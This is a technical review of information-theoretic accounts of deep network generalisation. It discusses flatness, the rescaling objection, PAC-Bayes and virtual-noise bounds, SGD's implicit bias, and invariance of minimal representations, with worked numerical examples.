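Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised the best-known objection to explaining generalisation by flatness. In a ReLU network, we can multiply the weights entering a hidden layer by any positive number and divide the weights leaving it by the same number. The network computes the same function, so it generalises as before, but the Hessian changes. Every minimum with a non-zero Hessian therefore has an equivalent minimum that is as sharp as we like in some direction. Dinh and colleagues also showed that if flatness is measured by the volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays low, this volume is infinite for every non-trivial minimum of such a network. They accepted that minima that generalise well tend to be flatter in practice, but argued that common definitions of flatness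 can't explain why.

The smallest example has one hidden neuron and computes w₂ max(w₁x, 0). For positive w₁, the loss depends only on the product w₁w₂. Suppose the best product is 1 and the loss has curvature 100 as the product varies. With λ = 1 and β = 1, the two codes give:

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Curvature for w₁ and w₂ | Gaussian code | Log-uniform code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 100 and 100 | 3.2 nats | 4.6 nats + constant |
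| (10, 0.1) | 1 and 10,000 | 54.1 nats | 4.6 nats + constant |

Under the Gaussian code, the description of the same function is 17 times as long after rescaling, mostly because one weight is now far from zero. Under the log-uniform code, the length depends on each weight's curvature multiplied by its square, which is 100 for both weights in both rows. The minimum at (10, 0.1) therefore holds no more information, although it is much sharper. This agrees with Achille and Soatto's reply to Dinh and colleagues that flat minima have low information, but sharp minima can have low information too.

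The log-uniform code avoids the rescaling objection, but its total probability is infinite, so its absolute code lengths are not meaningful. Achille and Soatto note that it is the only scale-invariant choice. Any proper pre-distribution over individual weights therefore has to assign different code lengths to some rescaled copies of the same network.

Others have corrected the flatness measure itself. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights, which cancels the effect of rescaling a whole layer. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* argues that rescaling each hidden neuron by a different factor can still change the corrected measures. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) also considers this neuron-by-neuron rescaling.

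Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, correct the PAC-Bayes bound instead. They show that its proof still works if we replace the weights with any quantities that determine the network's function. For a ReLU network, these can be the products of the weights along each path from input to output, together with the signs of the weights. Rescaling changes none of them. By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between two distributions of these quantities is never larger than the divergence between the corresponding distributions of weights. The exact divergence is impractical to compute beyond toy cases, because products of Gaussian weights aren't Gaussian and different paths share weights.

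Rouchouse and colleagues therefore search for the rescaling of the hidden neurons that gives the smallest ordinary KL divergence. For a Gaussian pre-distribution centred on zero, they prove that adjusting one neuron at a time converges to the single best rescaling. In the one-neuron example, this rescaling takes (10, 0.1) back to (1, 1). They tried the method on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million. The KL divergence typically fell to about a quarter and the bound to about half, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. An ordinary Gaussian code can therefore overstate the information severalfold in networks that nobody has deliberately rescaled.

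Reordering the neurons within a hidden layer also leaves the function unchanged, but accounting for this saves much less. For Zhang and colleagues' plain network, with three hidden layers of 512 units, it saves about 8,100 nats, or 0.005 nats per weight. Bernstein and Yue conclude that this symmetry doesn't explain why very wide networks generalise.

### Combining flatness with variation between training runs

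Achille and colleagues reply to Dinh and colleagues that flatness alone may not explain generalisation. In their approximation, I(w;D) depends on both the curvature and how far the final weights move when the training set changes. For the noisy average, the information is ½ log(1 + V/τ²), where V is the variance of the average between training sets. Setting the noise τ² to β/H, where H is the curvature, gives ½ log(1 + HV/β). Measuring the weight in units ten times smaller multiplies V by 100 and divides H by 100, so the information stays the same even though the curvature changes.

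V is hard to measure because it depends on training sets we don't have. To illustrate the idea, Achille and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, then replaced one training image and repeated the training. The final weights moved only a short distance relative to the curvature, which suggests that the network had not memorised that image. But they replaced only one image and viewed the result in a two-dimensional slice of the weight space.

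Peng and colleagues put the same combination into a bound on the generalisation gap. Earlier bounds for SGD add imaginary noise to the weights to keep I(w;D) finite, then add a penalty for the resulting change in loss. Wang and Mao's 2022 bound adds equal noise in every direction. When Peng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with smaller batches, the true gap fell but Wang and Mao's bound rose. Their own method adds another perturbation along flat directions, which are those that barely affect the loss. This perturbation may depend on the training data and the final weights. The resulting bound is small when separately trained networks differ mainly in flat directions. It fell with the true gap as the batches became smaller, and was only a few per cent above it.

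This accuracy is weak evidence that information in the weights determines the gap. Peng and colleagues report that the product of the information and flatness terms nearly vanishes. Most of the bound comes from the penalty for their extra perturbation, which they estimate using gradients on held-out images. They call this reliance on data outside the training set the bound's main limitation.

They also tested the bound by multiplying the weights of trained two-layer MNIST networks by a common factor. Larger weights made the networks more confident, which raised the loss on the roughly 4% of test images they misclassified, so the gap grew. Among correctly classified images, the gap eventually shrank as the weights grew. The new bound followed both changes when they put enough emphasis on reducing the information term. The earlier bounds responded weakly or in the wrong direction in the second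 case.

This test scales all the weights together, which changes the network's probabilities and therefore its loss. It does not answer Dinh and colleagues, whose objection concerns rescaling that multiplies one layer by a factor and divides the next by it, leaving the function unchanged. That kind of rescaling can make the trace of the Hessian, which appears in the bound, as large as we like.

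## Whether ordinary training keeps the information in weights low

Achille and Soatto proposed a training objective that penalises the information in the weights, but few people train networks with it. They concede that this seems to undermine the theory, and reply that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has much the same effect without an explicit penalty. They cite Pratik Chaudhari and Soatto, who found that under certain conditions SGD has a bias of a similar form, whose strength depends on the learning rate and the batch size.

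The random-label experiment limits how strong this hidden penalty can be. With an explicit penalty, memorising random labels stops being worthwhile once the multiplier β exceeds 1. Networks trained with ordinary SGD memorise them anyway, so any hidden penalty must be weaker than that. With true labels, it could still favour the solution that needs less information in the weights when several fit equally well.

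In their later paper, Achille and colleagues argue that the noise in SGD pushes the weights out of sharp minima and into flat ones. They argue that these flat minima have low Fisher information, and that low Fisher information leads to low Shannon information, I(w;D). The link between flatness and Fisher information is the easiest step to accept, because the Fisher matrix approximates the curvature of the loss.

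### How noise could drive training out of sharp minima

With batches of B examples, the random error in the gradient has a variance proportional to 1/B. Each update multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η, so the random part of the step has a variance proportional to η²/B, while the intended part is proportional to η. The ratio of that variance to the intended part, η/B, acts as a temperature T. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles T.

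Achille and colleagues then adapt the Eyring–Kramers law, which gives the average time that a randomly jostled particle takes to leave a valley:

escape time = (2π/|λ₁|) exp([U(w_s) − U(w*)]/T), where U(w) = L(w) + (T/2) log|F(w)|.

Here w* is the minimum, w_s is the lowest pass leading to another minimum, and λ₁ is the downward curvature at that pass. L is the training loss and |F| is the determinant of the Fisher matrix. U is called the free energy. Substituting it into the formula gives an escape time proportional to

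exp([L(w_s) − L(w*)]/T) × √(|F(w_s)|/|F(w*)|).

If two minima have the same pass and the same loss, but one has a Fisher determinant 100 times larger, the weights leave the sharper one in a tenth of the time. The temperature determines how much curvature matters relative to loss. Suppose a sharp minimum has a training loss 1 nat lower than a flat one, but its log|F| is higher by 6. At T = 0.1 the sharp minimum has the lower free energy, by 0.7, so in the long run the weights spend most of their time there, but at T = 1 the flat minimum has the lower free energy, by 2.

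The formula assumes isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore "does not apply to SGD", whose noise is much stronger in some directions than others. They cite an extension to uneven noise by Zeke Xie and colleagues, and argue that only the tendency towards flatter minima matters, not the exact escape time.

Two other difficulties remain. The escape time grows exponentially with the height of the pass, so if the pass is 20T above the minimum, the exponential factor is about 500 million and no realistic training run would escape. The formula also needs a non-zero determinant. For ten classes and 50,000 images, the Fisher matrix computed on the training set has at most 450,000 non-zero eigenvalues. A network with 1.65 million weights therefore has |F| = 0 everywhere, and we can't use log|F| to compare minima unless we add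 something to the matrix, as the Gaussian code does.

### What SGD's noise penalises

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, start from a different description of SGD. Earlier work had shown that, for small learning rates, SGD behaves as if it were minimising

training loss + (η/4) × average squared size of the batch gradient.

Among solutions with equal training loss, SGD should therefore tend towards the one whose gradients vary least between batches, which may not be the flattest. Xu and colleagues solved this problem exactly for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn. These networks have infinitely many equally good minima, some arbitrarily sharp. They found that minimising the combined objective leads to the same sharpness, measured by the trace of the Hessian, wherever training starts. This is the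 lowest possible sharpness only if the noise in the labels is equally strong in every output direction.

The reason is that sharpness counts every output's sensitivity equally, whereas the variation in the gradients weights each output's sensitivity by its label noise. SGD therefore makes the noisier outputs less sensitive and lets the less noisy ones become more sensitive. For a very deep network with two outputs, their formula implies that SGD's solution is about 3 times as sharp as the flattest one if one output's noise is 10 times the other's, and about 25 times as sharp if it is 100 times. When they switched from SGD to full-batch training partway through, the sharpening stopped. Uneven label noise also led to sharper solutions in non-linear networks, including transformers.

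This result may be less damaging for classifiers. If a classifier's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels, the average squared gradient on single examples equals the trace of the Fisher matrix, so SGD's hidden penalty would act on Fisher information directly. But a network that has fitted its training labels almost perfectly is usually overconfident. Even if it weren't, the penalty would act on the trace of the Fisher matrix rather than on the log-determinant that appears in the free energy.

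In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the noise itself is needed. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using the whole training set for every update, then added changes one after another, including an explicit version of the gradient penalty above.

| Training method | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
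| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With a limit on the size of each gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With the gradient penalty and double the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| With the penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

These runs still used random cropping and flipping of the images. To remove all randomness from training, Geiping and colleagues prepared ten altered copies of each image in advance. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, against 95.20% for SGD on the same copies. Random batches are therefore unnecessary for good generalisation on this task. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient didn't reproduce the benefit of random batches. Additive noise lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, and multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.25%.

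The experiment is compatible with a hidden penalty in SGD. Most of the improvement came from longer, more stable training, but the last two points came with the penalty that SGD is thought to supply. Adding the same penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already supplies it. The modified full-batch runs also ended in visibly flatter regions than the originals. The evidence therefore supports a preference for small gradients more than it supports escape from sharp minima by random movement.

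### From Fisher information to Shannon information

To get from the Fisher matrix of one trained network to I(w;D), which also depends on how far the weights move when the data change, Achille and colleagues use an approximation from neuroscience. Nicolas Brunel and Jean-Pierre Nadal developed it to study how groups of neurons encode a stimulus. For a single weight and a training set summarised by one number, it becomes

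I(w;D) ≈ H(D) − average of ½ log[2πeβ/(J²F)],

where J is how far the final weight moves per unit change in the data. J is a measure of stability, and J²F is the squared movement relative to the precision with which we need to know the weight. Either a flatter minimum or more stable training would lower I(w;D) if the other stayed the same.

The approximation assumes that the weights identify the training set almost exactly. Suppose the data are Gaussian, the final weight is proportional to the data, and we add Gaussian noise to the weight. If the weight's variance between training sets is 100 times the noise variance, the approximation gives 2.30 nats and the exact answer is 2.31. If it is only a tenth of the noise variance, the approximation gives −1.15 nats, which is impossible because information cannot be negative, and the exact answer is 0.05. The approximation is therefore least reliable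 for networks that hold little information about their data, which are the networks the theory is meant to describe.

Flatness and stability can also work against each other. When an example changes, an exact minimum moves by roughly the change in the gradient divided by the curvature. If the curvature is ten times lower and the gradient changes by the same amount, the minimum moves ten times as far. J²F rises tenfold, which adds about 1.15 nats of information. SGD may avoid this by stopping before the weights have moved far along flat directions, but that has to be checked for each training method.

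Peng and colleagues found signs of this conflict when they varied the learning rate used to train ResNet-18. The part of their bound that limits the mutual information changed in the opposite direction to the true generalisation gap. They suspect that a higher learning rate made the final weights vary more between runs, and that this outweighed the improvement in flatness.

### Experiments with smaller batches

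Achille and colleagues first tested the link with their toy model, which estimates the mean of 100 numbers using one weight, θ. The model's minima are equally good, but they are sharpest where θ is near zero. They trained the model on many datasets with different true means and recorded the final value of θ.

The Fisher and Shannon information were both highest when each batch contained all 100 numbers. With smaller batches, θ ended up farther from the sharp region and both measures fell. But Achille and colleagues calculated the Shannon information by assuming Gaussian noise around each final θ, with a variance equal to the inverse of the Fisher information. A flatter minimum therefore got more noise, which by itself lowers the Shannon information, so the two measures agree partly because of this assumption. The experiment supports at most a shared trend, since the best Gaussian code gave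 about a thousand times as many nats as the Shannon measure.

They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with different batch sizes. Smaller batches gave a much lower Fisher trace, as the temperature argument predicts.

The batch-size result has other possible explanations. In 30 epochs, a network makes about 11,700 updates with batches of 128 and about 1,500 with batches of 1,024, so the small-batch networks may have been at a later stage of training. The Fisher trace can also fall because a network becomes more confident. For a classifier with two labels, the Fisher information about its output score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one label. This falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to 0.001 at p = 0.999, whether the network has learned a rule or memorised the answer. SGD's noise was also not the only thing that could keep the information low, because these runs used weight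 decay, a crude penalty on the description length of the weights.

### The rise and fall of Fisher information

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, followed the Fisher trace throughout training. It rose quickly while the network learned to classify images, then fell once test accuracy was improving only slightly. They interpreted the fall as forgetting, in which the network removes redundant connections and discards irrelevant variation. The rise and fall resemble the two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported, but they concern the weights, and measuring them doesn't require sorting activations into bins to estimate mutual information.

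The main experiment imitated cataracts in young animals. Training used blurred CIFAR-10 images for some number of epochs, then clear ones for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the damage was permanent, with up to three times the normal error rate. When the blur lasted only 40 epochs, it did most harm if it began around epoch 30, and little or none if it began late in training. This sensitivity closely followed the Fisher trace of a network trained normally. Turning the images upside down for a time had almost no lasting effect. Replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them, perhaps because blurred images teach the network that fine detail doesn't exist.

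Networks trained on blurred images also had a higher Fisher trace, even after the images became clear. Achille, Rovere and Soatto attribute this to memorisation, since a network has to store labels case by case when blur hides what distinguishes the classes. That fits the view that worse generalisation goes with more information in the weights. But they also note that the early epochs largely determine the final performance, before the network reaches its final minimum, so the sharpness of that minimum may be "an epiphenomenon rather than the cause of good generalization". Growing confidence in the network's predictions would also make the trace fall late in training, so the fall doesn't establish that the network has lost any information about its training set.

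### Flatness without better generalisation

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) distinguishes the hypothesis that flat minima generalise better from the hypothesis that training tends to find them. The evidence that training settings affect flatness is much stronger than the evidence that flatness determines performance on new data.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, compared hundreds of networks using adaptive sharpness, which changes each weight in proportion to its size and so avoids the rescaling objection. In their CIFAR-10 networks, higher learning rates went with lower sharpness, as the temperature argument predicts. But lower sharpness did not reliably go with lower test error:

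- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative.
- Among 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. On one set of unusual test sentences, the errors of these copies ranged from 45% to 95%.
- Among 200 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, there was a strong positive correlation between networks with the same data augmentation, but not across the whole group.

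Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP that had reached flatter minima did worse on images unlike those used for fine-tuning. These versions had been trained with higher learning rates, which add noise. The higher rates led to flatter minima, but also changed more of what the original model had learned from a far larger dataset.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay and data augmentation often lead to sharper minima that generalise better. They argue that some functions, such as those with a tight boundary between classes, need sharp minima. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) suggests that in one class of matrix problems, flat minima generalise well only because they lie close to solutions with small norms.

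These results are stronger evidence against flatness than against information in the weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly measured the steepest rise in loss near a solution, whereas the information depends on the logarithm of the curvature in every direction and on the variation between training sets. Another measure of curvature may predict generalisation better. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025) use a soft rank of the Hessian, roughly a count of its sharp directions. They show that it accurately captures the expected generalisation gap for large training sets if the network's probabilities are well calibrated and some further conditions hold. They also report good estimates in experiments. There is no such guarantee for the largest eigenvalue or for the trace, which Achille and colleagues measured in ResNet-18.

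### What proofs with virtual noise establish

Several recent proofs bound the generalisation gap of SGD without assuming that I(w;D) is small. Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, explains the method, which Gergely Neu and colleagues introduced. SGD runs as usual, and the proof adds an imaginary second path:

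- real weights: w ← w − ηg
- noisy copy: w̃ ← w̃ − ηg + ε

Both paths use the gradient g calculated at the real weights, so w̃ is always w plus the accumulated noise. More noise reduces I(w̃;D) but increases the penalty for the difference in loss between the copy and the real network, although a flat minimum keeps that penalty small.

Variation between batches increases the information term in these bounds, the opposite of its effect in the escape argument. Each update carries information about the examples in its batch, and more variable gradients can carry more. Cutting the batch size to a quarter makes the gradient about four times as variable and quadruples the number of updates per epoch. If the total virtual noise and everything else stay the same, the information term in Wang and Mao's bound becomes eight times as large. This helps explain why the bound rose with smaller batches in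 Peng and colleagues' experiments.

Earlier proofs of this kind generally fixed the amount of virtual noise in advance. Partohaghighi lets it depend on the path SGD has taken so far, so the noise can be weaker in directions that have turned out to be sharp. The choice of noise can then carry information about the data, and the bound generally includes an extra term for this. In Peng and colleagues' tighter bound, the information terms nearly vanish. Both results show that a network can have a small generalisation gap even if its weights hold unlimited information about the training set, provided that a copy holding much less has nearly the same training and test losses. Neither result shows that SGD keeps I(w;D) low.

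## Whether limiting one kind of information limits the other

Achille and Soatto argue that limiting the information in a network's weights also makes its activations insensitive to nuisances. This can't follow from the definitions alone, because the copying layer in the earlier example has no information about the training set D in its weights but keeps everything about the input x in its activations z. So they first show that a representation is insensitive to nuisances if it keeps little information about x beyond the label, and then use noise in the weights to limit that information.

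### Minimal representations ignore nuisances

A nuisance n is by definition independent of the label y. For any nuisance and any sufficient representation z, Achille and Soatto prove that

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

The right-hand side is the information that z keeps about the input beyond what the label requires. The proof has three steps.

1. The label and the nuisance affect z only through x. By the data processing inequality, z therefore holds no more information about the pair (y, n) than about x, so I(z;y,n) ≤ I(z;x).
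2. The information about the pair splits into I(z;n) + I(z;y|n).
3. Because n and y are independent, knowing n can't reduce what z reveals about y. So I(z;y|n) is at least I(z;y), which equals I(x;y) because z is sufficient. Subtracting it from both sides gives the result.

In the earlier example, there are eight equally likely inputs, four in each class. An input's position within its class, n, has four possible values and is independent of the class. A layer that copies its input keeps 3 bits, so the inequality allows it at most 2 bits about n, and it holds exactly 2. A layer that outputs only the class keeps 1 bit and can hold no information about n.

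The converse requires a nuisance that accounts for everything in the input x except the label y. Achille and Soatto show that one always exists when the labels are discrete, because x can be written as a function of y and a random variable n that is independent of y. For this n, the inequality becomes an equality, apart from an error of at most H(y|x), the uncertainty about the label given the input. If the input determines the label, a sufficient representation is therefore as insensitive as possible to nuisances exactly when it is minimal. With ten classes and 20% random annotation mistakes, the error could be as large as 0.94 nats.

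This result means nobody has to list the nuisances in advance. Engineers can build insensitivity to small shifts into a network by using convolutional layers, but they can't do the same for every kind of clutter or lighting. A training method that lowers I(z;x) while keeping z sufficient makes z less sensitive to all the nuisances at once.

A feature correlated with the label doesn't count as a nuisance, however irrelevant it seems. If horses usually stand on grass, grass is informative about the label, and the theorem doesn't imply that a network will ignore it. A useful representation must also be sufficient for the label, since a constant output is invariant to everything but contains no information about the label.

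Depth also helps limit information about nuisances. If each layer's activations depend only on those of the layer before, this information can never increase from one layer to the next, so a last layer that is still sufficient is at least as insensitive to nuisances as all the earlier ones. Pooling and dropout tighten the limit by reducing the information that passes between two layers. In residual networks, skip connections let a layer depend on more than the layer just before it, so the argument holds between blocks of layers but not between single layers.

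### From noisy weights to noisy activations

Noise in a layer's weights makes its outputs noisy too, which limits how much information they can contain about the input. Achille and Soatto calculated this limit for a linear layer, z = Wx, with each weight multiplied by independent log-normal noise, which is always positive and has a Gaussian logarithm. The noise has mean 1 and variance e^α − 1, so a larger α means more noise.

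Their result also includes the *total correlation* TC(z), the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the layer's outputs and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is zero when the outputs are independent, in which case Achille and Soatto call the representation disentangled. They state that

g(α) ≤ [I(x;z) + TC(z)] / (number of outputs) ≤ g(α) + c, where g(α) = −½ log(1 − e^(−α)).

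The correction c is at most 1 and shrinks in proportion to 1 over the number of inputs.

The formula for g is easiest to understand with a single output. For a given x, the noise gives the output a variance of (e^α − 1) Σ w_i²x_i². If the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero, the output also varies across x, with variance equal to the average of Σ w_i²x_i². When many inputs contribute, the sum for a given x is close to this average, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 1/(e^α − 1), whatever the weights are. A Gaussian signal in Gaussian noise carries ½ log(1 + signal/noise) nats, which here equals g(α).

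| α | Typical noise, relative to the weight | Information per weight, before the arbitrary constant | g(α), nats per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131% | 0 nats | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 1.15 nats | 1.18 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.30 nats | 2.31 |

The third column uses their measure of weight information, −½ Σ log α_i. With equal noise on k weights, this measure gives I = −(k/2) log α, so α = exp(−2I/k). The published proposition omits the 2. Without it, 2.30 nats per weight would correspond to α = 0.1 instead of 0.01, and we would expect only about half as much information in the activations. With the 2 restored, the relation is simple: when the noise is small, the layer has about as many nats per output as it has per weight. (The proposition also describes g as an increasing function. It falls as α rises, so it increases with the information in the weights.)

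The result depends on several assumptions:

- We draw new noise for every input. With a single fixed set of weights, z is a deterministic function of x, and I(x;z) can be infinite.
- Each weight has its own noise. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position in the image, so its outputs share noise.
- The outputs are roughly Gaussian, both overall and for a given x. This is reasonable when each output adds up many inputs of similar importance.
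- The inputs are uncorrelated and don't have very heavy tails. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, which can push the information well above the upper limit. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST-sized image had the same Gaussian value and the weights were equal, an output with α = 0.1 would hold about 5.1 nats about the input instead of 1.2.
- For the lower limit, the inputs must also average zero. A constant input carries no information, however little noise there is. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the inputs to later layers generally break this condition. The published proof covers only the upper limit.

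Later layers can't recover information that an earlier layer has lost, so Achille and Soatto take the limit for a network with several layers to be the smallest of its layers' limits. Each layer's limit is its number of outputs times (g(α) + 1). They acknowledge that this can be loose, because it limits how much information a layer could pass on but doesn't measure how much of that is about x. The added 1 also keeps the limit at or above one nat per output. A convolutional layer with 9,408 outputs would therefore have a limit of at least 9,408 nats even with unlimited noise, although identifying one of ten classes takes only 2.30 nats.

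Kawaguchi and colleagues object that this measure of weight information depends only on the noise and ignores how the weights depend on the training data. If every α_i is 1, it equals zero whatever the network has learned. The objection is correct for the formula without its arbitrary constant. Log-normal noise never changes a weight's sign, so at α = 1 the signs alone could still hold up to 0.69 nats of information about D per weight. The measure can also be too high, as it is for the copying layer, where it is infinite because the weights have no noise, although they hold no information about D.

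The theorem links the information in the activations to the noise in the weights, and to I(w;D) only to the extent that this noise indicates what was learned in training. Under Achille and Soatto's training objective, the noise is a partial indication, because the precision that remains in the weights despite the penalty reflects what the task requires.

### Testing invariance on cluttered digits

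Achille and Soatto tested their prediction on MNIST digits. They added ten 4 × 4 squares to each image at random positions, as a nuisance they could control. They trained a convolutional classifier at several values of β, which sets how heavily training penalises information in the weights, and added noise to the weights of every layer except the first and last. They used the 9,408 outputs of the last convolutional layer before the classification as the representation z.

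To estimate I(z;n), they trained a second network, a discriminator. It took a pattern of squares and a set of activations as input, and estimated the odds that the activations came from an image with that pattern rather than from an image chosen at random. If an ideal discriminator gives odds of 4 to 1, the activations are four times as likely with that pattern as they are on average, and the log of this ratio is log 4, or 1.39 nats. The mutual information is the average of this log ratio over matching pairs.

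As β rose, the estimated information about the clutter fell, while the information about the digit stayed constant. The clutter estimate lay below the theoretical limit but followed a similar curve. The constant digit information matters because noise that overwhelmed the activations would have removed it too. But the label may have survived because it contains only 2.30 nats, which the network's 9,408 outputs can encode many times over. More detailed labels might not survive as well. Achille and Soatto also warn that their estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate, since a real discriminator may be far from ideal.

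Achille and Soatto couldn't generate the nuisances for photographs of faces, so they looked at reconstructions. They trained a classifier to predict 40 attributes of faces in the CelebA collection, then trained an image generator to produce faces that would give the same activations as the originals. At low β, the generated face closely matched the original, including the background. At higher β, it kept the hair colour, sex and expression but had a different background and hairstyle. This fits the theory, although they judged the match by looking at example images.

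Both experiments used an explicit penalty on the weights. They don't establish that ordinary training also makes activations ignore nuisances.

### Information that a network keeps but does not use

Ordinary classifiers seem to contradict the theory, because one can reconstruct the original image from their last-layer activations. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that such activations hold far more than the label and so can't be minimal. Their 2019 paper therefore introduced *effective information*, which excludes anything that a separate decoder could extract but the network doesn't use. The definition has three steps.

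1. Take the trained weights w and find the Gaussian noise that they tolerate at level β. Its covariance is βF⁻¹, where F is the Fisher information matrix, so directions that barely affect the network's output get the most noise.
2. Calculate the activations z_n using the noisy weights.
3. The effective information is I(x;z_n), the information about the input that remains.

This noise is chosen so that it barely changes the network's output. If it removes a detail of the image from the activations, the network can't have relied on that detail to classify the image. A decoder trained on the noise-free activations may still recover the detail.

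For small β, Achille and colleagues approximate how precisely z_n determines the input. Let A describe how the activations change with the input, and J how they change with the weights. The noisy activations then have covariance β J F⁻¹ Jᵀ, and the precision is

F_z|x = (1/β) Aᵀ (J F⁻¹ Jᵀ)⁻¹ A.

The published proposition has J F Jᵀ where the covariance in its proof implies (J F⁻¹ Jᵀ)⁻¹. With either expression, lower Fisher information in the weights gives lower effective information in the activations if A and J stay the same.

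The effect can be seen with a single weight w, where z = wx, w = 1 and β = 1. If F is 10,000, the weight tolerates noise of 1%, so z_n determines x to within about 1%. If F is 100, the noise is 10%, and the effective information is 2.30 nats lower. Achille and colleagues combine this effect with the result on minimal representations and conclude that a network with minimal information in its weights must learn a representation that is effectively invariant.

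Effective information also resolves the apparent conflict with invertible networks such as i-RevNet. Their hidden layers keep every detail of the input, but the effective information can still be low if the network uses little of that detail. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network as Dinh and colleagues described doesn't change the effective information, because the tolerated noise rescales with the weights.

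Effective information is hard to calculate for a real network. The inverse F⁻¹ doesn't exist when some directions have no effect on the output, as happens when there are far more weights than examples. The approximation also assumes that the activations almost determine the input, the opposite of what we expect from an invariant representation. The Fisher information falls when a classifier becomes more confident, so effective information can fall even if the hidden layers respond to clutter exactly as before. The experiments in the 2019 paper measured information in the weights but not effective information in the activations.

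### Compressed activations in a network that memorises

Conversely, compressed activations are not a sign that the weights have avoided memorising the training set. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019) established this in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* for networks that learn their own representations. If the encoder (the layers that produce z) learns from the training set, it can memorise the labels and still have highly compressed activations.

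Suppose there are a billion equally likely inputs and each label is an independent coin toss, so there is nothing to learn. The training set has 50,000 examples. The encoder outputs the stored label for each training input and 0 for every other input, and the rest of the network passes that output on.

The network makes almost no training errors but is wrong on half of all new examples, so its generalisation gap is 50 percentage points. Its activations are extremely compressed, with I(x;z) about 0.0004 bits, because they take only two values and nearly every input produces a 0. The representation is also sufficient, because the input contains no information about the label. It therefore comes close to Tishby's ideal. Under the exponential bound that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured, the gap would be at most 0.7 points.

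The memorisation is in the encoder's weights, which must hold at least 34,700 nats about D to reproduce 50,000 coin tosses. A penalty on I(x;z) would not prevent this, since I(x;z) is already almost zero.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues also studied encoders that are fixed before the data arrive. For these, compression does guarantee a small gap, but it may take far more data than the conjecture suggests. With two labels and a representation whose entropy is H bits, they prove that

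(2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples are enough to keep the gap within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The argument for the conjecture instead counts about 2^H values of z, without dividing H by ε.

The division by ε is necessary because a representation with low entropy can have a very large number of rare values. Suppose z has the same value 98% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to be any of 2^93 others. Its entropy is only about 2 bits. But a learner with a realistic amount of data will have seen almost none of the rare values, so it has to guess their labels and is wrong on about 1% of new inputs. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove that some representations with 2 bits of entropy need as many as 2^100 examples to reduce the gap to 1%.

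### Adding the encoder to the bound

Kawaguchi and colleagues proved bounds for both kinds of encoder. They replaced I(x;z) with I(x;z|y), the information that the activations keep about the input once the label is known. This equals I(x;z) − I(z;y), so it can fall to zero without losing information about the label. For a sufficient representation, it is also the upper limit on information about nuisances in Achille and Soatto's theorem. In the eight-input example, I(x;z|y) is 2 bits for an encoder that copies the input and zero for one that outputs the class.

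If the encoder is fixed independently of the training set, they prove that, with high probability and for large N, the generalisation gap is at most roughly

√((I(x;z|y) + 1)/N).

This leaves out logarithms and some factors that stabilise as N grows. The theorem applies, for example, when someone trains an encoder on one dataset, freezes it, and then trains only the later layers on another.

The proof separates the typical values of z from the rare ones. Each label has about 2^I(x;z|y) typical values, times a constant factor. The rare values have a total probability of order 1/√N, so they can't add much to the gap. The main term for the typical values depends on the logarithm of their number, and therefore on I(x;z|y) itself, whereas the conjectured bound had 2^I(x;z) under the square root.

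If the encoder φ learns from D, the bound becomes roughly

√((I(x;z|y) + I(φ;D) + 1)/N),

where I(φ;D) is the encoder's information about the training set. To prove this, Kawaguchi and colleagues collect the encoders that training is likely to produce, of which there are about 2^I(φ;D). They then require the fixed-encoder bound to hold for all of them at once, which adds I(φ;D) under the square root. The theorem allows us to use whichever layer gives the smallest bound. At the output layer, the encoder is the whole network, and the bound depends only on I(φ;D), much like Xu and Raginsky's bound on the average gap.

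The memorising network shows how the terms change between its two ends.

| Layer | I(x;z\|y) | Encoder's information about D |
|---|---|---|
| Input, where the encoder just copies x | 20.7 nats | 0 |
| Output | close to 0 | at least 34,700 nats |

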